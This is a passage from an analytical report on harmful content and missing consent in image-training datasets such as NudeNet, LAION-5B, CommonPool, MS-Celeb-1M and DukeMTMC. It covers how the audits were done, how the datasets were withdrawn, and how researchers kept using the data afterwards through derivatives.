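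An organisation with the legal authority to handle the collection could delete the 680 images, about 0.1% of the total, and somebody could retrain the model on the rest without losing much accuracy. This would deal with the abuse images that C3P knows about, but it wouldn't help the adults whose pictures the developer scraped. Cintaqia and colleagues were mainly concerned about those adults when they objected to such datasets in their review of 153 papers.

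*Evaluation without Generation* treats trained models as part of the problem. The team screened its adult images for known abuse and promised to delete both the images and the small add-on models trained on them once the paper was published. A team can do this if it hasn't shared its models, but a developer can't recall a program that thousands of people may have installed.

### The legal position of people who downloaded the images

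Maiberg writes that people who downloaded NudeNet could not have known what it contained unless they went looking, but that having the images on their machines would be "technically criminal". This is a little too strong for some countries. American federal law, for instance, punishes people who knowingly possess such material, which should protect a researcher who didn't know the images were there. That protection is much weaker for someone who has read C3P's announcement and still keeps the files.

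Farid warned Maiberg that hosting and distributing such images creates huge liabilities for the creators and researchers. Academic Torrents makes this worse because it relies on BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file usually send pieces of it to other downloaders at the same time. A graduate student who thought they were only downloading a dataset may therefore have passed abuse images on to strangers. The lack of intent makes no difference to the children in the pictures. NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes victims as traumatised again each time someone shares the material online.

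C3P sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and Maiberg reports that the site took the dataset down. That stops new downloads from the site but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

### What C3P recommends

C3P directs its recommendations at four groups:

- People who distribute or use training datasets should take appropriate steps to make sure that the data contains no abuse material, if necessary with an organisation that is able to verify images.
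- Distributors of datasets and models should give users a way to report illegal content.
- Research ethics boards should ask where a project's data comes from, and require reasonable steps to keep out abuse material and to protect children's privacy.
- Governments should regulate how people develop and use AI.

C3P's director of technology, Lloyd Richardson, calls the presence of known abuse material in these datasets "largely preventable". That seems right for large teams. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which introduces a dataset of captioned images, reports checking the images from one of its sources against PhotoDNA and relying on earlier filtering for the rest. A lone developer in 2019 would have found this harder because access to lists of known images was restricted. Access has since improved somewhat. IWF's *Image Intercept* offers hash matching to small businesses, but it is meant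 to protect online platforms, and someone checking a downloaded dataset at home may not qualify.

The recommendation to ethics boards would have helped with some of the 13 projects that used the images. A board can't see inside a dataset, so its review depends heavily on what it asks researchers to provide. The board that approved *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) found no major ethical concern provided that the people labelling the images saw nothing illegal, and the paper states that its dataset contains no such content. Under C3P's advice, a board would ask how such an assurance had been checked.

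Boards would probably miss the 29 projects that used only the classifier. C3P asks them to look into the "source data to be used by research teams", and a team that installs a ready-made detector could truthfully answer that it uses no photographs of people. Boards would also have to ask about the data behind any model the team plans to use. The launch post suggests that one person built NudeNet independently, in which case no board would have reviewed it. Russo, an independent developer, had no board to consult either.

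New laws looked unlikely in Canada at the time. Taylor reported that Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, had shown little enthusiasm for regulation, though the government had promised to criminalise sexual deepfakes.

### Responses since the announcement

NudeNet's developer has responded only informally. In an online discussion of Russo's case, a commenter who identified as the developer wrote that the pictures came from Reddit and other sources. The commenter said that they had built NudeNet in their free time, with one year's experience as an engineer, and could not realistically have reviewed every image. They also wondered whether releasing the data had been a mistake. The official documentation includes none of this, and in October 2026 notai-tech's package page still did not mention C3P's finding. On that page, the developer was looking for a new maintainer, having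 become busy with other things. In August 2026, the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, listed one news report and no response (*Incident 1349*). No publisher appears to have retracted a paper over NudeNet.

Publishers have acted over other datasets. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reports that Springer Nature searched its own publications for work that used a different discredited dataset, planned to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and began warning other publishers. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a dataset that included images from a Canadian dental journal, whose policy required written permission to use them. After someone alerted the journal, it was looking into the matter in June. By July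 it had complained to Kaggle, which hosted the dataset, and Kaggle had removed it. Nobody can easily alert the people pictured in NudeNet, because no public record shows who they are or which pages their pictures came from.

Retraction wouldn't suit every paper that used NudeNet. It usually means that readers shouldn't rely on the results, and a classifier's count of exposed body parts in generated pictures is no less accurate because of where its training images came from. For papers that relied on the classifier, a correction stating which version the team used and what is known about its training images would be more proportionate. Publishers have a stronger case for retracting papers that reproduce or redistribute pictures from the dataset, since leaving those papers online could spread the abuse further.

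## LAION-5B and the audit its published links allowed

The German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B in March 2022 as a table of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. Unlike NudeNet, which supplied images without their web addresses, LAION-5B supplied only the addresses, so anyone who wanted the images had to run a program that fetched them from the original websites. Developers trained several image generators on parts of the collection, including Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written descriptions. In December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that researched online harm, reported that the dataset included links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel 2023).

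### What LAION recorded about its sources

LAION took its links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. As Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B*, the team kept images that came with alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for screen readers, and used it as the caption. That gave about 50 billion candidates, many with captions that had little to do with the picture. To discard those, the team used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures and sentences about similar things get similar lists. The program compared each picture's embedding *u* with its caption's embedding *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

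cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, which together removed about 90% of the candidates.

Each remaining entry gives the image's address, caption, dimensions and similarity score. It also gives other programs' estimates of how likely the image is to have a watermark and how likely it is to be "unsafe", which mostly means sexual. The team tried to remove illegal images, again using CLIP embeddings. It kept other sexual and offensive images but tagged them so that users could decide what to exclude. About 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million, got the sexual-content tag.

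*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the announcement on LAION's website, described the dataset as "uncurated" and recommended it for research, though the table's licence did not restrict it to that use. It also reported that the safety classifier was 96% accurate on 3,000 test images. That test measured whether the classifier could tell sexual pictures from others, not whether it could recognise a child or a picture that someone had posted without consent.

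In the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, the team states that nobody notified the people concerned. On consent, the team reasons that LAION respected robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and concludes that "users consent to their sites being crawled". It adds that people in the photographs might not have agreed to the upload. Respecting robots.txt does not obtain consent from the people most at risk, such as a woman whose former partner posts her picture, because they do not control the site's file.

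The datasheet also records that the University of Washington saw no need for an ethics board review because the data was public, and that NeurIPS's ethics reviewers found no serious issues. However, Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, reports that reviewers raised severe concerns about harmful and copyrighted material, but the ethics reviewers recommended acceptance after acknowledging that the dataset would circulate anyway. The LAION-5B paper won a best-paper award.

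### How Thiel searched without opening the images

American law barred Thiel's team from viewing abuse material, even to confirm a suspicion. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) traces the project to a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a caption in LAION-5B that seemed to describe child exploitation. He had also noticed that someone had reported a similar entry to Hugging Face in August 2022. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway.

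Thiel described the audit in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team sent the web addresses of images to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetches each picture and reports any match with known abuse images, so no pictures reach the researchers' own computers. The addresses from the original tip produced no matches, but they led the team to plan a proper search, which began in about September 2023.

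Thiel recalled that the service accepts about five addresses a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion would take 37 years, while half a million would take about 28 hours. The team therefore started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe, and with entries that had suspicious captions.

The team passed the matches to C3P, whose staff may lawfully open such images. The staff removed false matches and sorted the rest, noting cases where they couldn't judge a person's age. The team then used LAION's published embeddings to find the entries closest to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, including some that hadn't ranked near the top by safety score, and the team ran the new candidates through PhotoDNA too.

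PhotoDNA recognises only known images, so the team also ran a Thorn classifier that looks for new ones, and sent the highest-scoring results to C3P. Finally, NCMEC gave the team access to a database of cryptographic hashes, which the team compared with those in the dataset's metadata. This check misses altered copies, but it doesn't require downloading the image, so it should work even if the link is dead.

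### Why the published counts differ

Reports about LAION-5B give at least four totals.

| Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 3,226 | Entries that Thiel suspected were child sexual abuse material |
| 1,008 | The part of those 3,226 that outside experts validated |
| 1,679 | "Instances" that Gupta attributes to the Stanford investigation |
| 2,236 | Entries that LAION removed in 2024 after comparing the dataset with lists of hashes |

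C3P could usually confirm an image only if its link still worked, and about 30% of the links Thiel's team checked were already dead. Others worked but were ambiguous. The remaining 2,218 suspected entries are therefore unconfirmed, but they may still show abuse. The 1,008 confirmed entries show that LAION-5B linked to abuse images, though the full 3,226 suspected entries are probably a better guide to what someone who downloaded the images early might have. Gupta's figure may come from a different version of the report, since Stanford's repository lists several modifications in the week after publication.

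Thiel expected the true number to be higher than 3,226. If dead links were as likely as live ones to have led to abuse images, the total would be about 43% more than the team found (1/0.7 times as many). That may be too low, because abuse images probably disappear faster than other pictures and lists of known abuse images are incomplete. Thiel's "gut feeling" was two to five times the number found, which should be treated as an expert's guess.

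None of these totals includes intimate images of adults. The Stanford report, as quoted in Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*, calls the presence of nonconsensual or borderline images in such datasets "essentially certain", but the audit couldn't count them.

### What a random sample would have found

A dataset's makers might hope to catch such a problem by checking a random sample. Let *p* be the share of abuse images in the dataset. One randomly chosen image is harmless, in this sense, with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* images in a sample are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the sample contains at least one abuse image is

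1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

C3P found nearly 680 such images among the 700,000 in NudeNet, so *p* is about 0.00097, and a sample of 1,000 images would have a 62% chance of including at least one. For LAION-5B, 3,226 in 5.85 billion gives a *p* of about 0.00000055, and even a sample of a million images would have only a 42% chance.

| Assumed abuse images | Chance of at least one in 1,000 | Chance of at least one in a million | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
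|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, 680 | 62% | more than the whole dataset | about 3,100 |
| LAION-5B, 1,008 (validated only) | 0.02% | 16% | about 17 million |
| LAION-5B, 3,226 (all suspected) | 0.06% | 42% | about 5.4 million |
| LAION-5B, 16,130 (Thiel's highest guess) | 0.3% | 94% | about 1.1 million |

LAION-5B's count of 3,226, like NudeNet's 680, is best read as a minimum. The formula also gives a best-case figure for sampling, because it assumes that the checker recognises every abuse image in the sample. If the checker recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 42% to 24%.

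Finding no abuse images in a random sample also doesn't rule out thousands in the full dataset. If someone checked a million random LAION-5B images without error and found none, they could be 95% confident that *p*, the proportion of abuse images, is below about three in a million, using the standard rule of thumb of 3/*n* for a sample of *n* images. Across 5.85 billion entries, that still allows for up to about 17,500 abuse images.

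Sampling would have been a sensible precaution for NudeNet if an organisation with the authority to view the images had done it. For LAION-5B, sampling is nearly useless, and looking at every image is not feasible. Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, calculates that one person working full-time would need 781 years to look at each image for one second.

Thiel's method worked because it looked first among the roughly 175 million entries that LAION had tagged as sexual. If nearly all of the 3,226 entries were in that group, a million random images from it would include about 18 of them on average, compared with about 0.5 in a million from the whole dataset. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because Thiel was more likely to find images where he looked first. However, LAION later compared the entire dataset with lists of hashes and found the same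 concentration. Audits of web-scale datasets should therefore check every item automatically and reserve human review for the items most likely to be a problem.

### Whether publishing the links exposed abuse or spread it

Schuhmann and colleagues had argued that an open dataset would let outsiders find problems that stay hidden in private ones. The audit confirmed this by finding such problems in LAION's own dataset. The links also helped to get pictures taken down at their source. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the image addresses to NCMEC and C3P, and removal was under way when the findings came out.

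Publishing links instead of image files also helps people who want their pictures removed. Once a website deletes a picture, nobody can download it through LAION-5B, whereas a dataset of image files would still contain it. The datasheet presents this as a way to withdraw consent, but it does not affect copies already downloaded.

LAION-5B also gave thousands of people a table in which some links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with captions and a public search tool. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, acknowledged the risk in 2021, writing in a public chat that distributing such a link might be illegal and that there was "no guarantee" the filters had caught everything. Thiel told 404 Media that people who downloaded the full set of images "absolutely have CSAM" unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

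LAION (2023), in *Safety Review for LAION 5B*, stressed that its datasets contain links and no images. This isn't a very convincing defence, since the links had little use except to fetch the images, and LAION supplied a program for doing so. The images were already online and Common Crawl had already archived the links, but LAION added the sorting and searching, which helped Thiel and could equally have helped someone looking for images of abuse.

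On balance, the case for publishing the links seems stronger, mainly because without them developers would still have trained models on the same pictures and nobody outside would have found out. But the case for publishing them to everyone is weaker. Thiel's team could have done the same audit if only vetted researchers had the full table, and LAION could have offered everyone else a tool that only checks whether a person's own photograph is in the dataset. There would have been fewer chance discoveries, though, because strict vetting might have kept out people like Champandard, who was following up a suspicion and wasn't part of any official audit.

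### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took down LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg journalists and not from Stanford, which had known about the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that there had been no contact. The complaint seems fair, because security researchers normally warn a product's maintainers before going public, and people could still download the table during those weeks.

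Cleaning the dataset was difficult because deleting the bad links and publishing the rest would let anyone with an old copy compare the two versions and get a list of abuse images. Thiel had started the project hoping to clean the data, but by the end he thought that websites should stop hosting it and that researchers might keep some copies to study.

LAION's solution was to remove far more than it needed to. LAION (2024), in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, describes how it hid the suspect links among tens of millions of other deletions. The new dataset, released on 30 August 2024, comes in two versions:

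- Re-LAION-5B research leaves out the links that matched lists of known abuse, and about 65 million other entries that had both a very high "unsafe" score and a suspicious caption.
- Re-LAION-5B research-safe also leaves out most other sexual images, for a total of about 176 million removals.

Users have to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research before they can get either one. The announced total of 5.53 billion entries is about 320 million below the original, a larger drop than these removals explain.

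To find the suspect links, LAION used hashes that it had computed in early 2023 to guard against attackers putting new pictures at old addresses. It compared these with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the IWF, and with others from Thiel, without opening any links. C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, Thiel's 1,714 and the IWF's 18, for a total of 2,236 without duplicates. A team with only the IWF's list would have found fewer than 1% of these, so how many a dataset's makers can find depends heavily on which lists they can get.

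LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential abuse known to its partners, and argues that this refutes claims of many thousands. Thiel's report calls its own count a significant undercount. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because LAION counted only links to images that C3P and the IWF already knew about in July 2024. Its figure doesn't cover images that nobody had listed. It is also unreliable for known images, because LAION compared only exact hashes. Thiel had supplied 3,114 hashes, and LAION doesn't explain why 1,400 of them matched nothing.

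LAION also points out that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead, but a dead link does not remove images that people had already downloaded. LAION urged those users to switch to the new version, or to use it to find and delete the suspect entries in their own copies, but it cannot make them do either.

Cleaning a dataset does not change the models that developers have already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face around the time of the dataset's re-release. Thiel estimated that other people had by then made thousands of models from it. How much the abuse images influenced any of these models is uncertain.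 The Stanford report considered some influence likely, but noted that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex.

### Ordinary photographs and personal documents

Hash lists don't help find family photographs, because no organisation keeps a list of those, but the links and captions in LAION-5B did. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the dataset included photographs of Brazilian children. *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials* (Roytburg, 2024) gives the number as at least 170 links to photos and personal details. In one case, according to heise online's *Human Rights Watch*, the dataset contained the names of two girls in a picture and of the hospital where it was taken. Those details made it possible to identify the girls, including for a stranger who meant them harm.

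The complaint about these photographs, which are not abuse images, is that neither the children nor their parents agreed to this use. In July, a second report, by Human Rights Watch (2024), made the same complaint about photographs of Australian children. LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove the links. It listed 399 links from Human Rights Watch and removed every one that matched, though it could not confirm private information in many of them. *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) gives a larger number, perhaps because it counts children rather than links and includes later findings.

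LAION responded to the Brazilian findings by arguing that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet, which it said would be the most effective protection. Removal is the most effective protection, since another crawler can pick up any picture that stays online, but it is unreasonable to hold families responsible when they can't act on a dataset they have never heard of. LAION also disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data word for word or pixel for pixel. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which Stable Diffusion produced images almost identical to ones in its training data. These experiments show that copying can happen, but not that it would happen with any particular child's photograph.

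Hong and colleagues themselves audited DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 dataset of 12.8 billion image links and captions that also came from Common Crawl. Its makers acknowledge that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. They took more precautions than LAION had, discarding images that a program judged sexual and running a face detector over the rest. The standard download program uses the detector's results to blur faces unless the user turns this off.

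The audit found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool, and Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés. They also estimate that the face detector used for blurring missed at least 100 million images of real faces. The dataset's makers had some warning, since the detector found only about 91% of faces in their own test. In a dataset of this size, missing 9% leaves a very large number of people unblurred.

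Problems this common are much easier to find by sampling than abuse images are. Hong and colleagues estimate that about one image in 128 shows a face that the detector missed, so a random sample of a thousand would contain about eight. Résumés are rarer, at roughly one in 94,000, so a sample of a million would contain about eleven. The makers could have found both problems before release with modest checking.

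Fixing the problems afterwards depends largely on the people in the data. Hugging Face offers a tool that lets people search CommonPool and ask for removal, but they first have to suspect that they are in it. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records through LAION-5B, whose links showed where the records were hosted. When this person asked for the records to be removed, one of the dataset's makers replied that the hosting website was responsible.

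### Training sets that outsiders cannot examine

LAION-5B and CommonPool have had bad publicity because their makers published enough for others to find the faults. Many companies publish much less. Schuhmann and colleagues list several private collections of the same kind, including the 6.6 billion image-text pairs that Google used for a model called BASIC. If that collection had contained suspected abuse images at LAION-5B's rate, it would have held about 3,600. Google may have filtered its data much better than LAION did, but nobody outside the company can apply Thiel's method to find out.

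Thiel told Hendrix that other generative models probably have the same problem to varying degrees, and worried that people would blame openness for what the audit had found. He preferred to let outsiders audit closed datasets too. But he thought that the makers of newer versions of Stable Diffusion, though they used safer training data, disclosed less about it. After seeing what happened to LAION, a company could reasonably conclude that publishing its sources brings mostly trouble, which is one argument for the legal disclosure requirements that the European Union and California have since introduced.

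Some companies have checked their own data. Google's researchers examined LAION-400M, which they had used for the first version of the image generator Imagen. They found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google never released that version. Outsiders know about this only because the researchers chose to report it.

Gupta suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to check a private dataset without publishing it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company might use one to prove to an auditor that it hadn't trained a model on any image from a list of known abuse images. Gupta calls the research a promising start. Even if it works at full scale, the proof would cover only images already on a list, so it could not have revealed the Brazilian children's photographs.

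## Tiny Images, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after their withdrawal

LAION cleaned LAION-5B and released it again, but three other image datasets were withdrawn permanently. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC in 2019, and a group at MIT withdrew Tiny Images in 2020. Other researchers kept using copies and derivative datasets, often without the terms and warnings from the original web pages.

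### What the 2020 audit found

MIT's Tiny Images, like the better-known ImageNet, takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* describes how, in 2006, the MIT team copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet and used a program to look up each one in internet search engines and download the pictures. This produced about 79 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. The team reported that 23% of them showed people. Some of the nouns were racial slurs, so the program filed pictures of people under those words.

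ImageNet has more than 14 million images, and its makers hired online workers to check the labels. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited a subset that researchers had used for years in an annual competition, with about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. They ran existing programs over the images to find faces, estimate age and gender, and score how sexual each picture looked. One face detector found 101,070 people in 83,436 images, between 6% and 7% of the subset.

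Five categories stood out because they showed mostly women and had high scores for sexual content. Guided by the scores, the audit found about 60 objectionable pictures in these categories, including pornography, exposed genitals, and women photographed secretly on beaches or from under their skirts. There may well be more, since the hand search mainly covered what the programs had flagged. Prabhu and Birhane argue that ImageNet's makers could have kept these pictures out by telling the workers to reject them.

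Using a commercial face search engine, Prabhu and Birhane easily matched women in such pictures to real identities, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. Anyone willing to pay a small fee could do the same, and could then blackmail them. (Some news reports placed the voyeuristic pictures in Tiny Images, but the audit found them in ImageNet.)

The audit also includes a table of six large datasets with pictures of people, from Open Images (9 million images) to Google's private JFT-300M (more than 300 million). The table lists zero consensual images for each. Prabhu and Birhane can't have checked every picture, and nobody outside Google can see JFT-300M, so the zeros are best read as meaning that none of the teams asked the people shown for consent. For Open Images, Prabhu and Birhane also found pictures of children from the photo-sharing site Flickr, followed a link back,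 and confirmed with the uploader that there had been no consent.

The MIT team withdrew Tiny Images after the press reported on a draft of the audit. In a letter quoted by TNW (2020), the team apologised and explained that a manual check could not guarantee the removal of everything offensive, because there were 80 million pictures and they were too small to recognise reliably. It asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. These reasons concern offensive content and have little to do with consent. A version without the slurs would have addressed them but still contained about 18 million pictures of people who had not been asked for permission. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) points out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets based on Tiny Images, stayed in use without a similar review.

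ImageNet's maintainers had started their own review in 2019, after an earlier critique of how the dataset labelled people. They judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive and removed more than 600,000 images. In 2021 they also blurred the faces of people who appear incidentally, which should make face searches harder. The voyeuristic pictures were in categories named after objects, which the 2019 removals did not cover. Luccioni and colleagues list no action aimed specifically at those pictures.

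### How Microsoft and Duke collected their pictures

Microsoft researchers built MS-Celeb-1M to train and test face recognition. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took the names of real people from Freebase, a public database of facts, and ranked them by how often they appeared on the web. The top million became the "celebrities" of the title. For the training data, the team used search engines to collect pictures of the highest-ranked people, without checking the pictures by hand. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts the total at about 10 million images of 100,000 people.

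A person whose name appears often on the web isn't necessarily famous. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that MS-Celeb-1M included people who simply have to maintain an online presence, which presumably means many journalists and academics. Guo and colleagues don't mention consent. They argue that recognising celebrities "represents public interest" and that choosing popular people made it easier to find pictures they could redistribute. This argument is reasonable for a head of state but weak for the 90,000th person on the list.

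DukeMTMC is video of people walking to class at Duke. Researchers recorded 85 minutes from each of eight campus cameras on one day in March 2014, choosing the breaks between lectures because the paths were busy. Ristani, Solera and colleagues (2016), in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking*, report that five people spent a year matching individuals across the cameras, which produced tracks of 2,834 people. The researchers made the dataset to test programs that follow someone from one camera to the next, and the paper's first example is airport security tracking a suspect. The section on the data describes the video resolution, the bags and umbrellas people carried, and the overcast weather, but doesn't mention consent or ethics approval.

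Duke's ethics board had approved recordings in a "defined indoor space" and a dataset available only on request, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The researchers instead recorded outdoors and put the data on a public website. One of them said that posters had warned passers-by and that nobody had asked to be left out. This is poor evidence of consent, because students may not have read the posters and could hardly have guessed that military academies would download the video.

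### How the makers withdrew them

In 2019 the researcher Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace investigated who was using such datasets, and the Financial Times did so separately. Harvey and LaPlace found that SenseTime, Hikvision and two other companies that had supplied Chinese police with face recognition software had tested software on DukeMTMC or datasets extended from it. Two Chinese military academies had also used it. Duke took down the dataset's website on 25 April 2019, and a university spokesman told The Duke Chronicle that there was no way of knowing what people had done with the data. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M at about the same time.

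The three withdrawals gave users very different amounts of information.

| Dataset | Reason given | Where the makers gave it | Request to stop using copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | Offensive content that they could not reliably remove | The dataset's own website | Yes, and to delete them |
| MS-Celeb-1M | "The research challenge is over" | A reply to a newspaper | No |
| DukeMTMC | Recording and release broke the ethics board's terms | Statements to the student newspaper | No |

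In 2020, the Microsoft and Duke sites showed only filler text or an error message, with no explanation. People then asked for copies on public forums. Two of the posts mentioned the privacy investigations, so their writers knew about the objection and apparently didn't think it applied to them. A clear notice might have changed a few minds, but Luccioni and colleagues report that people also kept using Tiny Images, whose makers had been much more explicit about its withdrawal.

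### Counting the papers

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) measured how much researchers used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after their withdrawal in 2019. For comparison, they included Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a popular set of news photographs that its makers have not withdrawn.

For "Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship", Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan collected every paper that an academic search engine listed as citing MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Many researchers cite only the derivative they used, so the team also searched these papers for the names of derivatives, and added all papers that cited any derivative that had at least 100 citations itself. This produced 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW. They sampled 20% of each group or 400 papers,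 whichever was smaller, spread across the years of publication. Peng then read the 946 sampled papers and recorded which dataset, derivative or trained model each had used, if any.

| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Models trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

These samples contained a fifth of the papers, so the totals suggest about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 alone. In an early blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, 116 of them through derivatives.

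The estimates are probably too low, since the team knew it had missed some derivatives and didn't look at use outside published research. But a paper from 2020 may report experiments its authors ran before April 2019, so not all of these uses show somebody ignoring a withdrawal. A single reader classified all the papers and could not tell exactly which dataset 42 of them had used. None of these weaknesses seems large enough to change the conclusion that hundreds of papers used withdrawn data.

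Duke's removal of its own copy almost ended use of the original, which accounted for only one of the 73 uses. But 63 of them involved DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative made of cropped pictures for re-identification (recognising the same pedestrian in different cameras), which was still free to download. The team found seven derivatives of DukeMTMC, two of which were still available with original pictures when it checked, and eight of MS-Celeb-1M, of which five were. It also found that 20 collections of code containing models trained on MS-Celeb-1M were still available.

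Some derivatives add information that the original dataset did not have. Across the three datasets, Peng and colleagues found four derivatives that label people by gender, three by race or ethnicity, and two by other attributes such as attractiveness. A stranger or a program may therefore have assigned a race label to someone who never agreed to be in MS-Celeb-1M. Some of this work has a good purpose. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes two datasets that researchers built from MS-Celeb-1M to test whether face recognition is fair.

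### Where the record of origin drops out

The path of a single photograph shows how this happens. Suppose it shows a newspaper reporter. (The reporter is invented, but the datasets and licences are real.)

1. The newspaper publishes the photograph on its website. Anyone who sees it there knows who she is, who published it and whom to contact.
2. A search engine returns the photograph to Microsoft's program. MS-Celeb-1M now contains a small copy, a crop of her face and a key that identifies her in Freebase. Microsoft's website carries the licence, which allows only non-commercial research and forbids people to pass on the dataset or anything derived from it.
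3. Another team removes wrongly labelled pictures, lines up the faces and releases the result as MS1MV2. The name no longer mentions Microsoft or celebrities, and some people use other names for the same files. Peng and colleagues quote a programmer asking whether "ms1m-v2" and "ms1m-arcface" were one dataset.
4. Microsoft takes down its website and the licence with it. The terms survive only in a web archive, where few people who download MS1MV2 will look for them.
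5. A programmer trains a face recogniser on one of these cleaned versions and publishes the weights. Of 21 such collections that Peng and colleagues examined, three kept the non-commercial restriction. Nine had a licence that permits commercial use and nine had no licence.
6. A researcher uses the data and describes it in a paper as "a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M". Seven of the sampled papers did something like this without identifying the version, so a reader couldn't tell which files the experiment involved.

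By the last step, the reporter's picture has lost its web page, its licence and most of its name. Each team recorded what it needed for its own experiment, and few readers would have asked for more, so these details could disappear without anyone hiding them. Peng and colleagues looked at 60 papers that used one of the three datasets or a derivative, and only six gave a web address for the data.

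A company that trained a model on pictures licensed only for non-commercial use would clearly break the licence, but it can get nearly the same result by downloading a model that somebody else trained on them. It is unclear whether this is legal. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions of the question, in which representatives of major software projects suggested that it was generally allowed but would not give an official answer.

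DukeMTMC's derivatives were better documented. The original licence required anyone who adapted the data to use the same terms, and all four derivatives that Peng and colleagues could check did so. *DukeMTMC4ReID* (2017) names DukeMTMC as its source in the abstract and explains that the pictures come from eight surveillance cameras at Duke. Yet tracing data to its source helps only if the first team wrote down what people had agreed to, and the 2016 DukeMTMC paper doesn't mention consent. Duke's ethics board knew the terms that the researchers had broken, but the makers of derivatives could not have copied them from the paper.

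### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use withdrawn face data. VGGFace2's makers withdrew the face dataset after Harvey and LaPlace's investigation. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a survey of synthetic alternatives, lists VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M as unavailable from their original sources but warns that people frequently redistribute such datasets online. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) tests a way to make face search systems forget particular people. It uses VGGFace2 as one of its test datasets and describes it only by size, as 3.31 million images of 9,131 people.

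*How Private is Private?* (2026) compares methods of altering faces so that programs can't recognise them, and uses MS1MV2. It is more open about the problem than most papers. It states that the makers of all its source datasets collected pictures without individual consent, and it names MS-Celeb-1M as the parent of MS1MV2. It says the parent's collection "has drawn community scrutiny", which is a mild description given that the maker has withdrawn the dataset.

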